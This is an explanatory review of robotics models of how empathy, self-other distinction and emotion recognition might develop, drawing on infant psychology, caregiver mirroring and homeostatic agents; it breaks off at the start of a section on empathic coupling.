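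Asada can give up the claim that newborns make no distinction at all between self and other, because his account of empathy requires only that infants cannot yet assign emotions to themselves or someone else. The rooting study does not rule that out.

### Mirror neurons and the order of evolution

Asada writes that the mirror neuron system supports the interpersonal stage from inside and the caregiver from outside. Mirror neurons, first found in macaque monkeys, fire when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Asada uses them to connect imitation with contagion. Seeing a movement activates the observer's own version of it, and this bodily resonance may evoke the matching emotion. In people, the system also seems to respond to movements without a goal, though he calls this controversial.

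Mirror neurons alone cannot distinguish self from other, because they respond to both people's actions. At most, they match one's own actions to another's, and some other signal has to indicate whose action it was.

Asada thinks that motor resonance may be largely hard-wired, or at least functional very early. *Where do mirror neurons come from?* proposes instead that mirror neurons develop through associative learning. Before learning, the neurons that encode the sight of an action have no systematic connections to the neurons that help produce it. These connections strengthen as infants see and perform the same action at about the same time, both when they watch themselves and during social interaction. On this account, interactions with a caregiver help produce the mirror system, so the system cannot be an inborn basis for those interactions. Asada's proposal could still hold if mirror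 neurons are learned, and the robot model he uses for its first steps assumes that they are.

Asada bases the order of the steps partly on the work of the primatologist Frans de Waal, who compared empathy to a Russian doll with contagion at its core and perspective-taking in its outer layers. De Waal's theory is about the evolution of species, but Asada writes that the same order holds in development "if 'ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny'", meaning if a growing individual repeats the evolution of its species. Biologists long ago abandoned this doctrine as a general law.

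Asada could drop the condition for much of the sequence, because psychologists can observe the order in children. For example, he cites Moll and Tomasello's finding that children understand at 24 months, but not at 18, that another person may not see what they see. There is less support for placing envy and schadenfreude last. Asada cites an argument that they evolved under social pressures among early hunter-gatherers, but gives no ages at which children first show them.

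### A robot whose vision starts out blurred

Since no computational model of the whole sequence existed in 2014, Asada reviewed models of its parts. For the first steps, he used the model from Nagai, Kawai and Asada's *Emergence of mirror neuron system* (2011). They accepted that mirror neurons arise through associative learning but objected that existing versions of the theory could not separate self from other. To solve this, they started the robot with blurred vision. It cannot at first distinguish its own waving arm from someone else's, so it links the sight of either one to its own command to wave. As its vision sharpens, it begins to tell the two apart, but both stay linked to the command.

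*視覚の精緻化が導くミラーニューロンシステムの発達モデル* (Kawai, Nagai and Asada, 2011), a Japanese paper on the same model, describes the experiment. An infant-like robot faced an experimenter, and each could wave the right arm, the left arm or both arms, up and down or from side to side. The robot chose one of these six gestures at random. The experimenter responded two or three seconds later, copying the robot 30 per cent of the time and otherwise choosing at random. If his random choices covered all six gestures, he made the robot's own gesture about 42 per cent of the time (0.3 + 0.7/6) and each of the others about 12 per cent.

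The robot registered only movement in the camera image. At first the program reduced a gesture to four numbers, the amount of movement in each of four directions. At the middle level it divided the gesture into four image regions, eight directions and two time periods, which gives 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 numbers. At the final level it used nine regions, eighteen directions and four periods, or 648 numbers. Without separate periods, the code could not register that the experimenter had moved late.

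The program sorted these codes into visual categories and linked each category to the motor commands by a simple rule:

$$w_{ij}(t+1)=w_{ij}(t)+\alpha(v_i)\,\beta(m_j)$$

Here *w* is the strength of the link between visual category *i* and motor command *j*. The term β is 1 if the robot has just executed that command and 0 otherwise. The term α is largest for the category that best fits what the robot sees, smaller for close neighbours and negative for categories further away. When a category splits in two, each half starts with a copy of the old links. This copying preserves the link between the robot's command and the other person's gesture after the robot's vision has improved.

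The researchers trained the model on 120 recordings, ten of each gesture by each partner, over 350 learning steps. Early on, most categories mixed the robot's gestures with the experimenter's, but by the end nearly all contained only one or the other. The robot had also linked its commands to both its own gestures and the experimenter's matching ones. A version with sharp vision from the start learned the links to its own gestures but showed no clear links to the experimenter's. After training with vision that sharpened gradually, the robot could imitate two gestures in a row, with some delay.

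A follow-up by Kawai, Nagai and Asada (2012), in *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning*, made the caregiver's part smaller still. The experimenter now chose every gesture at random. The researchers also replaced the three levels of vision with filters whose blur narrowed gradually:

$$\text{width}=Z-(Z-1)\,\psi$$

*Z* is the full range of what the filter smooths, such as the number of video frames in a recording, and ψ rises from 0 to 1 as vision matures. In a 90-frame recording, about three seconds long, the blur in time would shrink from 90 frames to one. The 90-frame blur would hide a two-second delay that would be obvious with a one-frame blur. The researchers cite evidence that five-month-old infants struggle to tell a live image of themselves from one delayed by two seconds, so some blurring in time is plausible in infants.

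They measured success as the average strength of the correct links between commands and the experimenter's gestures, divided by the average strength of the other links. Over twenty runs, the best schedules kept vision poor for longer and then improved it quickly. One successful version let vision improve only when the number of visual categories had not changed for at least five steps. In a separate variation, Baraglia (2012) found that more varied, human-like movements also strengthened the links.

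The 2012 result is hard to reconcile with an account based on caregivers. The experimenter neither imitated the robot nor coordinated his choice of gesture with it, yet the robot learned to match his gestures with its own and to tell the two apart. It matched them because they looked alike under blurred vision. It may have told them apart as much by the camera's viewpoint as by timing, because it saw the experimenter's whole upper body but only the arms of its own. No variable in the program represented a self. The researchers knew which categories contained the robot's own movements and labelled them as such.

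The model also contains no affect. The robot has no need, distress or comfort, and vision is its only sense. Asada acknowledges that the model concerns imitation and not empathy, but he places it between step 1 and a point between steps 2 and 3 because he considers the two closely connected. The placement rests on the assumption that what a robot learns about movements will carry over to emotions, and this is the part of the proposal that most needs testing.

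### Matching the felt body with a seen one

Robots have used other clues to tell themselves apart from others. In *Self Detection In Robots*, a robot learns the usual delay between sending a motor command and seeing the resulting movement, then uses that delay to classify what it sees as "self" or "other". In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead had a robot match the posture it saw with the posture it sensed through proprioception. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are, which a robot gets from sensors in its joints.

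Their humanoid had 29 joints and viewed the scene through a fixed camera almost two metres in front of it, so it saw itself from outside. Existing software cut out the silhouettes of the two bodies in each image. The program then had to pick the silhouette that fitted the robot's joint angles and heading, without prior information about which body was the robot's or what shape a robot had.

Two neural networks converted the joint readings and each silhouette into lists of numbers, and the program calculated a similarity *s* between the readings and each silhouette. It turned the similarities into weights:

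$$\alpha_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau}+e^{s_2/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.003$$

Because τ is small, slight differences in similarity produce large differences in weight. If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, the better match receives about 97 per cent of the weight. The program combined the silhouettes according to their weights, and training rewarded it when the joint readings matched the combination from the same moment better than combinations from other moments. A human bystander's posture does not depend on the robot's joint angles, so putting weight on the bystander made the right moment harder to identify. The program gradually shifted weight to the robot's own silhouette.

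Chen and colleagues tested the method on separate images from two datasets, one of 25,667 real images of the robot with a person and one of 9,000 simulated images of two identical robots. They also gave the task, in which guessing would be right half the time, to general-purpose models that process images and text.

| Method | Robot and person | Two robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' full method | 99.69% | 99.50% |
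| Same method with equal weights | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |

The two-robot result is more convincing because the bodies looked the same and only posture could distinguish them. Chen and colleagues describe the general models as at or only marginally above chance, but LLaVA's 77 per cent is well above it. LLaVA may have been recognising a robot by its appearance, since its advantage vanished when both bodies were robots.

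The robot then used the chosen silhouettes to learn a three-dimensional model of its own body. The model's overlap with the true shape was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, as good as with perfectly labelled silhouettes. When the researchers swapped half the silhouettes for those of the other body, the overlap fell to 0.11. Using a similarly learned model of its hand, the robot moved the hand close enough to a night-light to switch it on in 44 of 50 attempts.

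Chen and colleagues note that infants also tell self from other before they have a detailed representation of their bodies, and suggest that this order may reflect a general principle. But they designed the robot to follow the infant's order, so its success shows that the order works, not that it is necessary. Their images also always contained two bodies, one of them the robot's, and the program as they tested it has no way to conclude that neither body is its own.

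The study is a strong counterexample to one part of Asada's proposal, because the robot acquired a self–other distinction without a caregiver, turn-taking or any affect. The person in the scene was there only as something for the program to rule out, and synchrony with that person would have made this harder. If two identical robots faced the same direction and matched each other's posture at every moment, both silhouettes would fit the joint readings equally well, and the program could only guess which was the robot's own.

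### "Whose movement is this?" and "whose distress is this?"

Suppose this humanoid also has a distress variable that rises when a child cries. The robot's own needs put its distress at 0.1 and the crying adds 0.6, for a total of 0.7. The robot can pick out its own body in more than 99 per cent of images, but this does not help it tell which part of the distress came from the child. The total is stored inside the robot, and neither part is linked to a body it can see.

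The robot could try something similar to matching posture. If it had learned how much distress its own condition usually causes, it would predict 0.1 and could attribute the remaining 0.6 to something else. It could then search for a cause and find the child. This would require a record of its needs and a model of how they affect its distress, and Chen and colleagues' robot has neither.

Even so, the two questions differ in kind. A waving arm belongs to one body or the other, but the distress of 0.7 belongs to the robot whatever caused it. Asking whose distress it is means asking whose trouble produced it and whose relief would end it. A robot with contagion alone would seek comfort for itself, while one that had assigned the 0.6 to the child might comfort the child, and might keep trying even after someone had stroked the robot's head and lowered its own distress.

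Helping would not prove that the robot had distinguished itself from others. *Predictive Learning of Sensorimotor Information as a Key for Cognitive Development* (Nagai, 2015) contrasts two explanations of why infants help. According to the emotion-sharing theory, they feel concern for another person's needs, which requires a self–other distinction. According to the goal-alignment theory, they adopt the other person's goal as if it were their own, which does not require one. Nagai and her colleagues built a robot on the second principle in 2014. It learned to predict the results of its own actions and then watched a person. If the person failed to complete an action, the outcome differed from the robot's prediction, and once the difference passed a threshold, the robot performed the action itself. It did this without sharing any distress, and it used the same predictor for its own actions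 and the person's.

In *Predictive learning*, Nagai (2019) extends this idea into a general theory. An infant's own body becomes almost perfectly predictable, while other people remain moderately predictable and toys switch between predictable and unpredictable. Infants learn to tell the three apart by the size of the prediction errors each produces. Nagai thinks that being unable to do this early in life helps infants, because they respond to another person's unfinished action as if it were their own. Helping then begins as an attempt to reduce prediction error, with no social motive.

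No model published since 2014 appears to run through all seven steps of Asada's sequence, but Nagai and her colleagues tested the theory piece by piece. *Cognitive Development Based on Sensorimotor Predictive Learning*, a page from her laboratory, describes one model for self–other cognition, a second for helping and a third in which touch from a caregiver lets pleasant and unpleasant states develop into categories such as happiness and anger. The model that separates self from other has no emotions, and the emotional model learns categories of emotion but not whose emotion it is. In 2018, Pitti called cognitive architectures of the kind Asada proposed "still speculative". Chen and colleagues observed in 2026 that researchers studying imitation, coordination and the understanding of other minds still take the boundary between self and other as given.

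The infant studies do not fill the gap either. Rooting shows that infants respond to whose touch they feel. The paintbrush video tests whether they can tell whose body is on the screen, if it tests anything about the self. Martin and Clark's recordings come closest to testing whether babies can tell whose distress they hear, but the babies could have passed by recognising a voice.

Researchers could test Asada's central claim by combining existing parts. They would give robots an internal state that another's distress can raise, as some designers have since done. One group of robots would first take turns with a caregiver until they could tell their own movements from the caregiver's. Another group would have the same amount of contact without turn-taking. Both groups would then hear another's cry while their own needs were met. If turn-taking teaches a distinction that carries over to feelings,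 the first group should need fewer examples to learn that comforting the other, and not themselves, ends the distress at its source. If both groups learned equally fast, empathy and self–other distinction might still appear at the same age in a child, but the distinction would not be helping empathy develop.

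## Learning emotions from a caregiver's mirroring

An infant has to recognise a feeling as distress, rather than, say, anger, before she can work out whose distress it is. Gergely and Watson proposed in *The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring* (1996) that she learns this from her parents, who show her own emotions back to her in exaggerated form. Several roboticists have since built machines that learn from a partner's face in roughly this way.

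### The social-biofeedback hypothesis

Gergely and Watson's social biofeedback theory takes its name from biofeedback training. In this training, an adult who cannot feel the tension in a forehead muscle watches a display that tracks it, and with practice can sense the tension without the display. In the theory, the parent's face and voice serve as the infant's display.

The theory assumes that an infant has emotions before she can detect them. Her body produces anger or fear automatically, but *The social construction of the subjective self*, a later restatement of the theory, describes these states as non-conscious at first and inaccessible to introspection. According to *Natural Pedagogy and Emotions*, the theory also assumes that infants at first mainly represent stimuli from outside the body. An infant would therefore learn about a face more easily than about the tightness in her own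 chest.

Suppose the infant's toy rolls under the sofa and she starts to cry. Her father pulls down the corners of his mouth much too far and says "Oh, how sad!" in a sing-song voice. Gergely and Watson call this display "marked" because the exaggeration distinguishes it from how he looks when he is sad. She can tell from the exaggeration that the sadness is not his, and what usually follows when he is sad does not happen. She then has to connect the display with something else, and she connects it with her own state because it appears when she cries.

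To make that connection, she needs to detect contingency, the degree to which one event depends on another. Watson measures this dependence in both directions. If the father makes a sad face after eight of her ten cries, the probability of a sad face given a cry is 0.8. But he may also make eight sad faces while reading the newspaper, and then the probability that she has just cried, given a sad face, is only 0.5. If she can tell the marked faces from the ordinary ones and ignores those he makes at the newspaper, the second probability rises to 1. Marking therefore helps her learn, as well as protecting her from a mistake about her father.

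Once the infant connects her father's display of sadness with her own feeling, she has a second representation of her sadness, modelled on his display, which she can use to recognise the state and attribute it to herself. The mirroring also helps to calm her, which Gergely and Watson attribute partly to her discovery that she can control his face. They expected faulty mirroring to cause problems. A father who looks truly frightened by her fear gives her another reason to be afraid, and one who responds to her anger with a marked display of sadness teaches her to mistake her anger for sadness.

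Experiments with video links have tested whether young infants notice whether a face is responding to them. In 1985, Murray and Trevarthen let babies of about two months and their mothers interact over live video, then replayed an earlier recording of the mother. She smiled and talked as before, but no longer in response to the baby, and the babies became upset or turned away. Rochat and colleagues failed to find the effect in 1998, but Nadel and colleagues found it again in 1999. Even if the effect is real, it shows only that infants notice when a face stops responding to them, not that a responsive face teaches them what they feel. Testing that directly would require raising infants without mirroring, but a roboticist can run the equivalent experiment with a robot.

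### A robot that learns from mirrored faces

Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007), in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting*, cited Gergely and Watson and built a robot on a closely related idea, intuitive parenting. This is caregivers' habit of copying or exaggerating an infant's expressions without thinking. The robot had to learn which of the caregiver's facial expressions goes with which of its own internal states.

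An earlier conference paper, *Categorization of internal state and facial expression by observing others* (Watanabe, Ogino and Asada, 2006), had already taken the robot's states from the psychologist James Russell. His model arranges emotions on two axes, from unpleasant to pleasant and from sleepy to aroused. Delight, for example, is pleasant and aroused, and gloom is unpleasant and rather sleepy. The robot's state is a point in this space. Events around the robot move the point, and the robot's face changes with it. The researchers took the facial expressions from psychological studies too.

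Each round of learning then has four steps. Something happens to the robot and changes its state. The robot shows the state on its face. The caregiver copies or exaggerates that expression. Finally, the robot strengthens the association between its current state and the face it sees. The researchers used Hebbian learning, which strengthens the link between two units that are active at the same time. In its simplest form, the rule is

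$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,s_i\,f_j$$

Here *s* is the activity of internal state *i*, *f* is how strongly the camera image matches facial category *j*, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, if the robot is fully in a gloomy state (*s* = 1) and the caregiver's sad face matches its category at *f* = 0.9, the link between gloom and sad faces grows by 0.09. Links to inactive states do not change.

After training, the robot can use these links in the other direction. When it sees a person looking gloomy, the sight activates its own gloomy state, and it looks gloomy too. Watanabe and colleagues called this a sympathetic response, and Asada later described it as a development from emotional contagion to affective empathy. It seems closer to contagion, because the robot has one internal state and the model, as described, doesn't record whether an event or another person's face produced it. Asada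 sketched a possible brain structure for the model in which the amygdala holds the learner's own state and part of the cingulate cortex holds a reflection of the caregiver's. A robot built this way could distinguish its own state from the caregiver's, but Asada offered the structure as an approximate draft.

The robot also differs from Gergely and Watson's infant in ways that affect what the experiment can show. In their theory, the infant must not mistake her father's marked, or exaggerated, sadness for his own feelings. The robot learns from mirrored faces and then uses what it has learned to respond to the caregiver's feelings, so it has to treat exaggerated and ordinary expressions as alike. That may be a sensible way to acquire empathy, but it removes the distinction that was supposed to direct the infant's attention to herself.

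The other difference is that the robot's program can read its internal state accurately from the first step, because the learning rule includes *s*, the activity of that state. The infant cannot at first detect her own emotion, and mirroring is supposed to reveal it. The robot uses its own states to learn what other people's faces mean, but it does not learn what those states are. To model the hypothesis more closely, a researcher could give a robot many noisy bodily readings that are similar for sadness and anger, and test whether it learns to separate the two sooner when a caregiver mirrors them with different facial expressions.

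### How reliable the mirroring has to be

Caregivers misread infants and are sometimes looking elsewhere. A small calculation shows how much error a learner can tolerate. Suppose the robot has two states, contentment and distress, and each occurs half the time. The caregiver shows the matching face with probability *p* and the opposite face otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is distressed when it sees a sad face is

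$$P(\text{distress}\mid\text{sad face})=\frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p+0.5\,(1-p)}=p$$

If the robot is distressed half the time and content the other half, and the caregiver mirrors it correctly 80 per cent of the time, a sad face indicates distress with probability 0.8. Over 100 rounds, the robot would see about 40 sad faces while distressed and 10 while content, so the correct link would be four times as strong as the wrong one. If the caregiver were correct only 50 per cent of the time, the robot would see about 25 sad faces in each state and could not learn anything about its state from them, however long it trained.

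When the caregiver is right less than 50 per cent of the time, the robot can learn again, but it learns the reverse. If the caregiver is right only 20 per cent of the time, a sad face predicts contentment with probability 0.8. The robot would do well with this caregiver but misread everyone else. By this measure, a consistently mistaken caregiver is worse than one who responds at random, which agrees with Gergely and Watson's worry about parents who mirror the wrong emotion.

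Learning is harder when the robot has some emotions more often than others. If the robot is content 90 per cent of the time and the caregiver is still right 80 per cent of the time, 100 rounds would give the following counts.

| | Robot content | Robot distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver smiles | 72 | 2 |
| Caregiver looks sad | 18 | 8 |

A sad face now coincides with contentment more often than with distress. The simple Hebbian rule adds up coincidences, so it would link sad faces more strongly to contentment, even though the caregiver is usually right. The robot can correct for this by dividing each count by how often the state occurs, which shows that the caregiver looks sad in 18 out of 90 contented rounds (0.2) and in 8 out of 10 distressed ones (0.8). In Watson's account, infants get the same information by measuring contingency in both directions. Counting coincidences alone is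 enough only if the caregiver mirrors distress more carefully than contentment, as many parents probably do.

### When the caregiver stops responding

Edward Tronick and colleagues published an experiment in 1978, known as the still-face experiment, in which mirroring stops altogether. A parent plays with an infant, holds an expressionless face for a few minutes, and then resumes play. During the still period, many infants first try to win the parent back by reaching out or, when they are older, clapping. Infants typically smile less and look away during this period, and their mood often stays low for a while after play resumes.

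Ogino and colleagues modelled this with a virtual robot on a computer screen and a person acting as the parent. Watanabe's model had assumed that infants communicate. To explain why they do, Ogino and colleagues proposed a need for relatedness, a drive to be in contact with other people. As Hiolle and colleagues describe the model, the robot's state again has two dimensions, pleasure and arousal. Arousal depends on novelty, stress and how aroused the person seems. To judge novelty, the robot learns to predict what the person will most likely do next. Pleasure depends on how pleased the person seems, relatedness, and whether the robot expects to see a particular emotion.

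When the person stopped responding, the robot's pleasure dropped, as it does in infants. The drop by itself is weak evidence for a need for relatedness, because the robot's pleasure partly copies the person's and would fall when the smile disappeared even without such a need or any expectations. A better test would compare robots with different histories. If expectation matters, a robot that has played happily with someone should lose more pleasure at that person's still face than a robot meeting the person for the first time. Hiolle and colleagues criticized the model for a different reason: it did not connect the caregiver's behaviour with the robot's exploration and learning.

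### From pleasant and unpleasant to particular emotions

Gergely and Watson assume that an infant's emotions already come in distinct kinds and that mirroring makes her aware of them. An older view holds that the kinds themselves develop. After observing infants in an institution, the psychologist Katharine Bridges proposed in 1932 that a general excitement separates into distress and delight in the first months, and that distress later divides into emotions such as anger, disgust and fear. Atzil and Gendron take a modern version of this position in *Synchrony promotes the development of conceptualized emotions*, arguing that a caregiver in synchrony with an infant both regulates her affect and helps her form concepts of emotion.

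Takato Horii, Nagai and Asada modeled this process with a virtual infant that interacts with a virtual caregiver, who expresses emotions by face, voice and touch. They tested two hypotheses about how the infant learns to tell these emotions apart. The first, tactile dominance, is that touch separates pleasant from unpleasant more clearly than sight or hearing does. A newborn may not be able to interpret an angry face, but a stroke and a rough grip feel different from the start. The second, perceptual improvement, is that the infant's senses are imprecise at first and gradually sharpen, as in the robot with blurred vision that Nagai and Asada used to study imitation.

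The researchers ran the model with and without each mechanism, and emotion perception developed better with both. Touch can give the infant a rough division into good and bad while her other senses are still poor. As those senses sharpen, she can find distinctions within each half, such as between anger and sadness. If the model is right, an infant with precise senses from birth, or one whom nobody touched, would find the categories harder to learn.

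However, the categories existed in advance, because the modellers had the virtual caregiver express distinct emotions. The infant discovered that structure in the caregiver's behaviour. This is a reasonable model of learning to perceive emotions, but it leaves out the infant's own anger as a bodily state with a cause. So does a second approach by Horii and colleagues, a program that infers a hidden emotional state from the signals it has and uses that state to predict the signals it lacks. It can predict a smiling face from a cheerful voice, for example. They used the program to let a robot express emotions, estimate a person's emotion and decide which signal to attend to next.

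### The imitation game

Sofiane Boucenna, Philippe Gaussier and colleagues asked how a robot could learn to recognise expressions without being told which was which. They argued on theoretical grounds that such a robot, if it produces expressions from its internal states, can learn what a face means only if it regularly sees that face while in the matching state. So the parent has to imitate the baby, at least at first, rather than the other way round. Their argument therefore requires the 50 per cent case from the calculation above.

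In their experiments, published in full in 2014, a robot head made sad, happy, angry, surprised and neutral expressions. It held a randomly chosen expression for about two seconds, returned to neutral for another two, and then chose again. The researchers asked a person sitting in front of it to copy its face. After two or three minutes they switched off the random choice, and the robot began to copy the person. It had learned to associate what it saw with the expression it had been making at the time.

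The robot did this without a face model or a program to find faces in the camera image. A later version used the rhythm of the game to detect when it was learning from somebody who was playing, because a partner who takes turns with the robot changes expression at predictable moments, unlike a lamp or a bookshelf. Once it had learned expressions this way, it could learn to distinguish faces from other things. Boucenna and colleagues concluded that recognising a face may be harder for an infant than recognising an expression. Engineers usually design systems to find the face first.

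The robot in the game learned from only one part of mirroring, the matching of expressions. The participants did not need to sympathise with the robot or even think about emotions, because they could copy an eyebrow movement as they might copy a hand gesture. The robot's internal states were not emotional either. A random generator chose when it was "sad", whereas Watanabe's robot at least changed state in response to events.

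### Learning words for needs

The robot in *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition* (Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2023) has three homeostatic variables, for hunger, thirst and curiosity, which run down over time. A cookie, a drink and a teddy bear replenish them. The robot cannot fetch these objects, so it has to ask for them, but it starts with no meaningful words. The system extends a 2022 model by Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero.

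The robot calculates its motivation to satisfy each need from a drive, *d*, which is the gap between the variable and its ideal value, and from *s*, the strength of any suitable object in view:

$$m_i=d_i+d_i\,s_i$$

If the robot's drive for food is 0.6 and it sees a cookie with strength 0.5, its motivation to eat is 0.6 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.9. If its thirst is 0.7 and it sees no drink, its motivation to drink stays at 0.7, so it would ask for food first. When one motivation reaches a threshold, the robot babbles a two-syllable word such as "nana" or "wada", using syllables common in the babbling of eight-month-olds. The person guesses what it wants and hands over an object. The word gets a reward of +1 if the object is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a positive reward makes the robot more likely to use that word the next time it has the same need.

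Markelius and colleagues also varied how the robot showed satisfaction. In one condition, each need had its own response. The robot nodded for a drink, moved its arms happily for a cookie and wagged its antennae for the teddy bear, with a different sound for each. In the other condition, it made the same movements but in random order. Psychologists call the first arrangement differential outcomes training, and it tends to help people remember which response goes with which cue. The researchers hoped that a person who learned faster would also teach the robot faster.

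Six healthy adults, three in each condition, saw a simulated robot on a laptop. Each session lasted about ten minutes and had 12 to 16 rounds. The researchers measured progress by the robot's average reward over the last five rounds. A person who guessed would choose correctly a third of the time, giving an average of about −0.33, while four correct choices in five would give 0.6. Average reward was higher when each need had its own response, but the robot did not reliably settle on a suitable word for each need in either condition. With so few participants, the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers treat the study as a pilot.

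The learning rule may have slowed the robot's learning. Suppose a hungry robot says "wada" and the person offers the teddy bear. The person now suspects that "wada" means cookie or drink. But the robot has just penalised "wada" as a word for hunger, so it is less likely to use it the next time it wants a cookie. The two corrections work against each other. Some participants tried to work out the words by elimination, which would be hard when the robot kept changing how it used them. A robot that waited for several failures before giving up a word might learn faster.

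In this system, the robot's learning affects whether its needs are met. It gets a cookie when the person understands its word and stays hungry when the person misunderstands. The two simulated agents in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study also agreed on words for their internal states, but neither could do anything for the other. The system involves no mirroring, and the robot, like Watanabe's, can detect its own needs without help.

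### What the designer and the caregiver supply

All of these systems learn something, but each also starts with a good deal.

| Model | Built in | The partner's part | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Pleasure and arousal, and the expressions for them | Recognises and mirrors the robot's expression | Which face goes with which state |
| Ogino and colleagues | A need for relatedness, and rules for pleasure and arousal | Plays, then stops responding | What the partner is likely to do next |
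| Horii and colleagues | The value of touch, and senses that sharpen | Expresses distinct emotions | Categories of emotional expression |
| Boucenna and colleagues | Expressions and randomly changing states | Copies the robot on request | Which face matches which of its own expressions |
| Markelius and colleagues | Three needs and a stock of syllables | Guesses the need and offers an object | Words for the needs |

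If the expressions of Watanabe's robot were reversed, so that it smiled when its state was unpleasant, the caregiver would still smile back, and the robot would learn by the same rule that smiling people are unhappy. The robot does learn, since it could have learned either connection, but the correct result depends on designers who gave it a human smile and a caregiver who already knows what smiles mean.

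A defender can answer that evolution does the same for infants. In a 1988 study that Watanabe and colleagues cite, Rosenstein and Oster found that newborns make different faces at sweet, sour and bitter tastes, before anyone could have taught them to. Parents also have a lifetime of experience reading faces. An infant who smiled when in pain would have the same problem as the reversed robot. If an inborn repertoire does not make a child's emotional development fake, it should not count against a robot's.

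This answer works well for the expressions and for needs like hunger, but less well for the space of internal states. Russell derived his two dimensions from studies of how adults judge and group emotions, so a robot that starts with them already has a summary of the finished adult system. Newborns may well have something like pleasure and arousal, but building the adult dimensions into a robot does not test whether they do. Horii's model requires fewer assumptions here, since it starts from pleasant and unpleasant touch and lets finer categories form.

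Evolution also did not work toward a chosen result, whereas a designer who wants a robot to acquire happiness and anger can choose a starting point that makes them easy to reach. Researchers can guard against this bias by removing one built-in part at a time. For example, they could replace pleasure and arousal with readings of battery charge, motor temperature and joint strain, and test whether a caregiver's mirroring leads the robot to group these readings into anything that resembles an emotion.

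### A simulated infant in a caregiver's arms

Most simulated infants in developmental robotics have no caregiver with a body. Robots that do have a partner often receive a caregiver's touch as a single number, such as the signal from the exploring Nao's head sensors. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) addresses this by adding a simulated woman to MIMo, an existing simulated infant with joints, two camera eyes and about three thousand touch sensors. A 2025 extension by López and colleagues had already let MIMo grow from one age to another.

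Vaculinova and Hoffmann recorded an actor as she held and caressed a newborn-sized doll. Cameras tracked 43 markers on her suit and others on the doll's head. In eight scenes of at most 40 seconds each, she swayed with the doll against her chest, held it on her shoulder, held it away from her to look at its face, or stroked its back. They then scaled a simulated caregiver to the actor's measurements and made it repeat her movements. The simulated infant is limp, like the doll, so its posture depends on gravity and the caregiver's arms.

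The simulator then records where and how strongly the infant is touched, and what it sees. The researchers also labelled each touch as coming from the infant's own body, the caregiver or the surroundings. In the stroking scene, the caregiver mostly touched the infant's back, where an observer with a video camera could easily miss the contact. Growth alone can change what a baby feels in the same embrace. When the researchers replayed the same movements with a two-month-old body instead of a newborn one, the touches shifted from the legs towards the torso, because the larger body no longer nestled in the caregiver's arms.

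To check the simulated contacts, they covered the actor's upper body in skin-safe paint, had her hold the doll in three poses, and compared the paint marks with the simulator's output. The simulator found most of the touched areas but largely missed touches to the head, which it represents as a plain sphere. The simulated infant also touches its own body in the wrong places. It does so mainly when the caregiver's movements press its limbs against its trunk, whereas real infants actively explore their own bodies.

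For research on mirroring, the simulator supplies realistic sensory experience but no emotional learning. MIMo has no need, arousal or comfort in these scenes, and it learns nothing from them. The label that identifies the caregiver's touch comes from the physics program, which tracks which bodies have collided. An infant has to work this out, perhaps from the double sensation of touching herself. The label could still be very useful for testing whether a model trained on the unlabelled sensations had learned to tell its own touch from its mother's.

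Replay also removes the contingency on which Gergely and Watson's theory depends. The simulated mother would sway and stroke in the same way even if a future version of the infant could scream. If the infant had two equally frequent states that changed independently of the recording, the mother's behaviour would match them no better than chance. A model of mirroring would also need a caregiver whose face changes, since these recordings capture body movements.

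Vaculinova and Hoffmann propose eventually making both partners active, so that each responds to the other. Their recordings could then help test social biofeedback. One simulated infant could grow up with a caregiver who responds to its expressions, while a second receives an exact replay of that caregiver's touches and facial expressions, which were responses to the first infant. If social biofeedback is right, only the first infant should learn to recognise its own states.

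## Shared needs and artificial pain

A robot that has learned to recognise a sad face may still do nothing to help the sad person. Watanabe's robot took on a matching state and Boucenna's robot copied the expression, but neither had any way to help, or any reason to. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man explored whether homeostasis could provide a reason by simulating agents that could feed a hungry partner. The agents learned to do so only when the partner's hunger disturbed the agents' own regulation. Asada has proposed that pain could play a similar role in robots and eventually lead to morality.

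### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complained that researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals they are. An organism has its own goal of staying alive. They proposed machines that would likewise regulate their own condition, drawing on soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials. They expected such machines to show "equivalents to feeling", work better in a range of environments, and help researchers study consciousness.

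In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's university, Crable describes how a program might do this. The program would treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. Undesirable actions would upset that balance. Damasio told Crable that an empathic machine must also behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

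In this work, an agent is vulnerable if a decline in its condition makes it worse at looking after itself, as when a starving animal becomes too weak to hunt. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a neural network whose outputs could impair its own computing machinery. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the relationship between data and labels kept changing, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. This supports the claim that vulnerability can help a learner, but the network had no partner to care about.

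### Homeostatic reward and coupling

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring it the most reward over time. Usually the designer attaches the reward to a task. In the homeostatic version, which Keramati and Gutkin introduced in 2011, the reward comes from the agent's own body:

$$r_{t+1}=\beta\,(D_t-D_{t+1})$$

*D* is the drive, a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state, and β is a scaling constant. Suppose the drive is the square of an energy level whose ideal value is 0, and β is 100. A meal that raises energy from −0.8 to −0.7 lowers the drive from 0.64 to 0.49, so the agent receives a reward of 15. An agent whose condition does not change receives no reward.

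Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, added a partner's drive to the agent's own:

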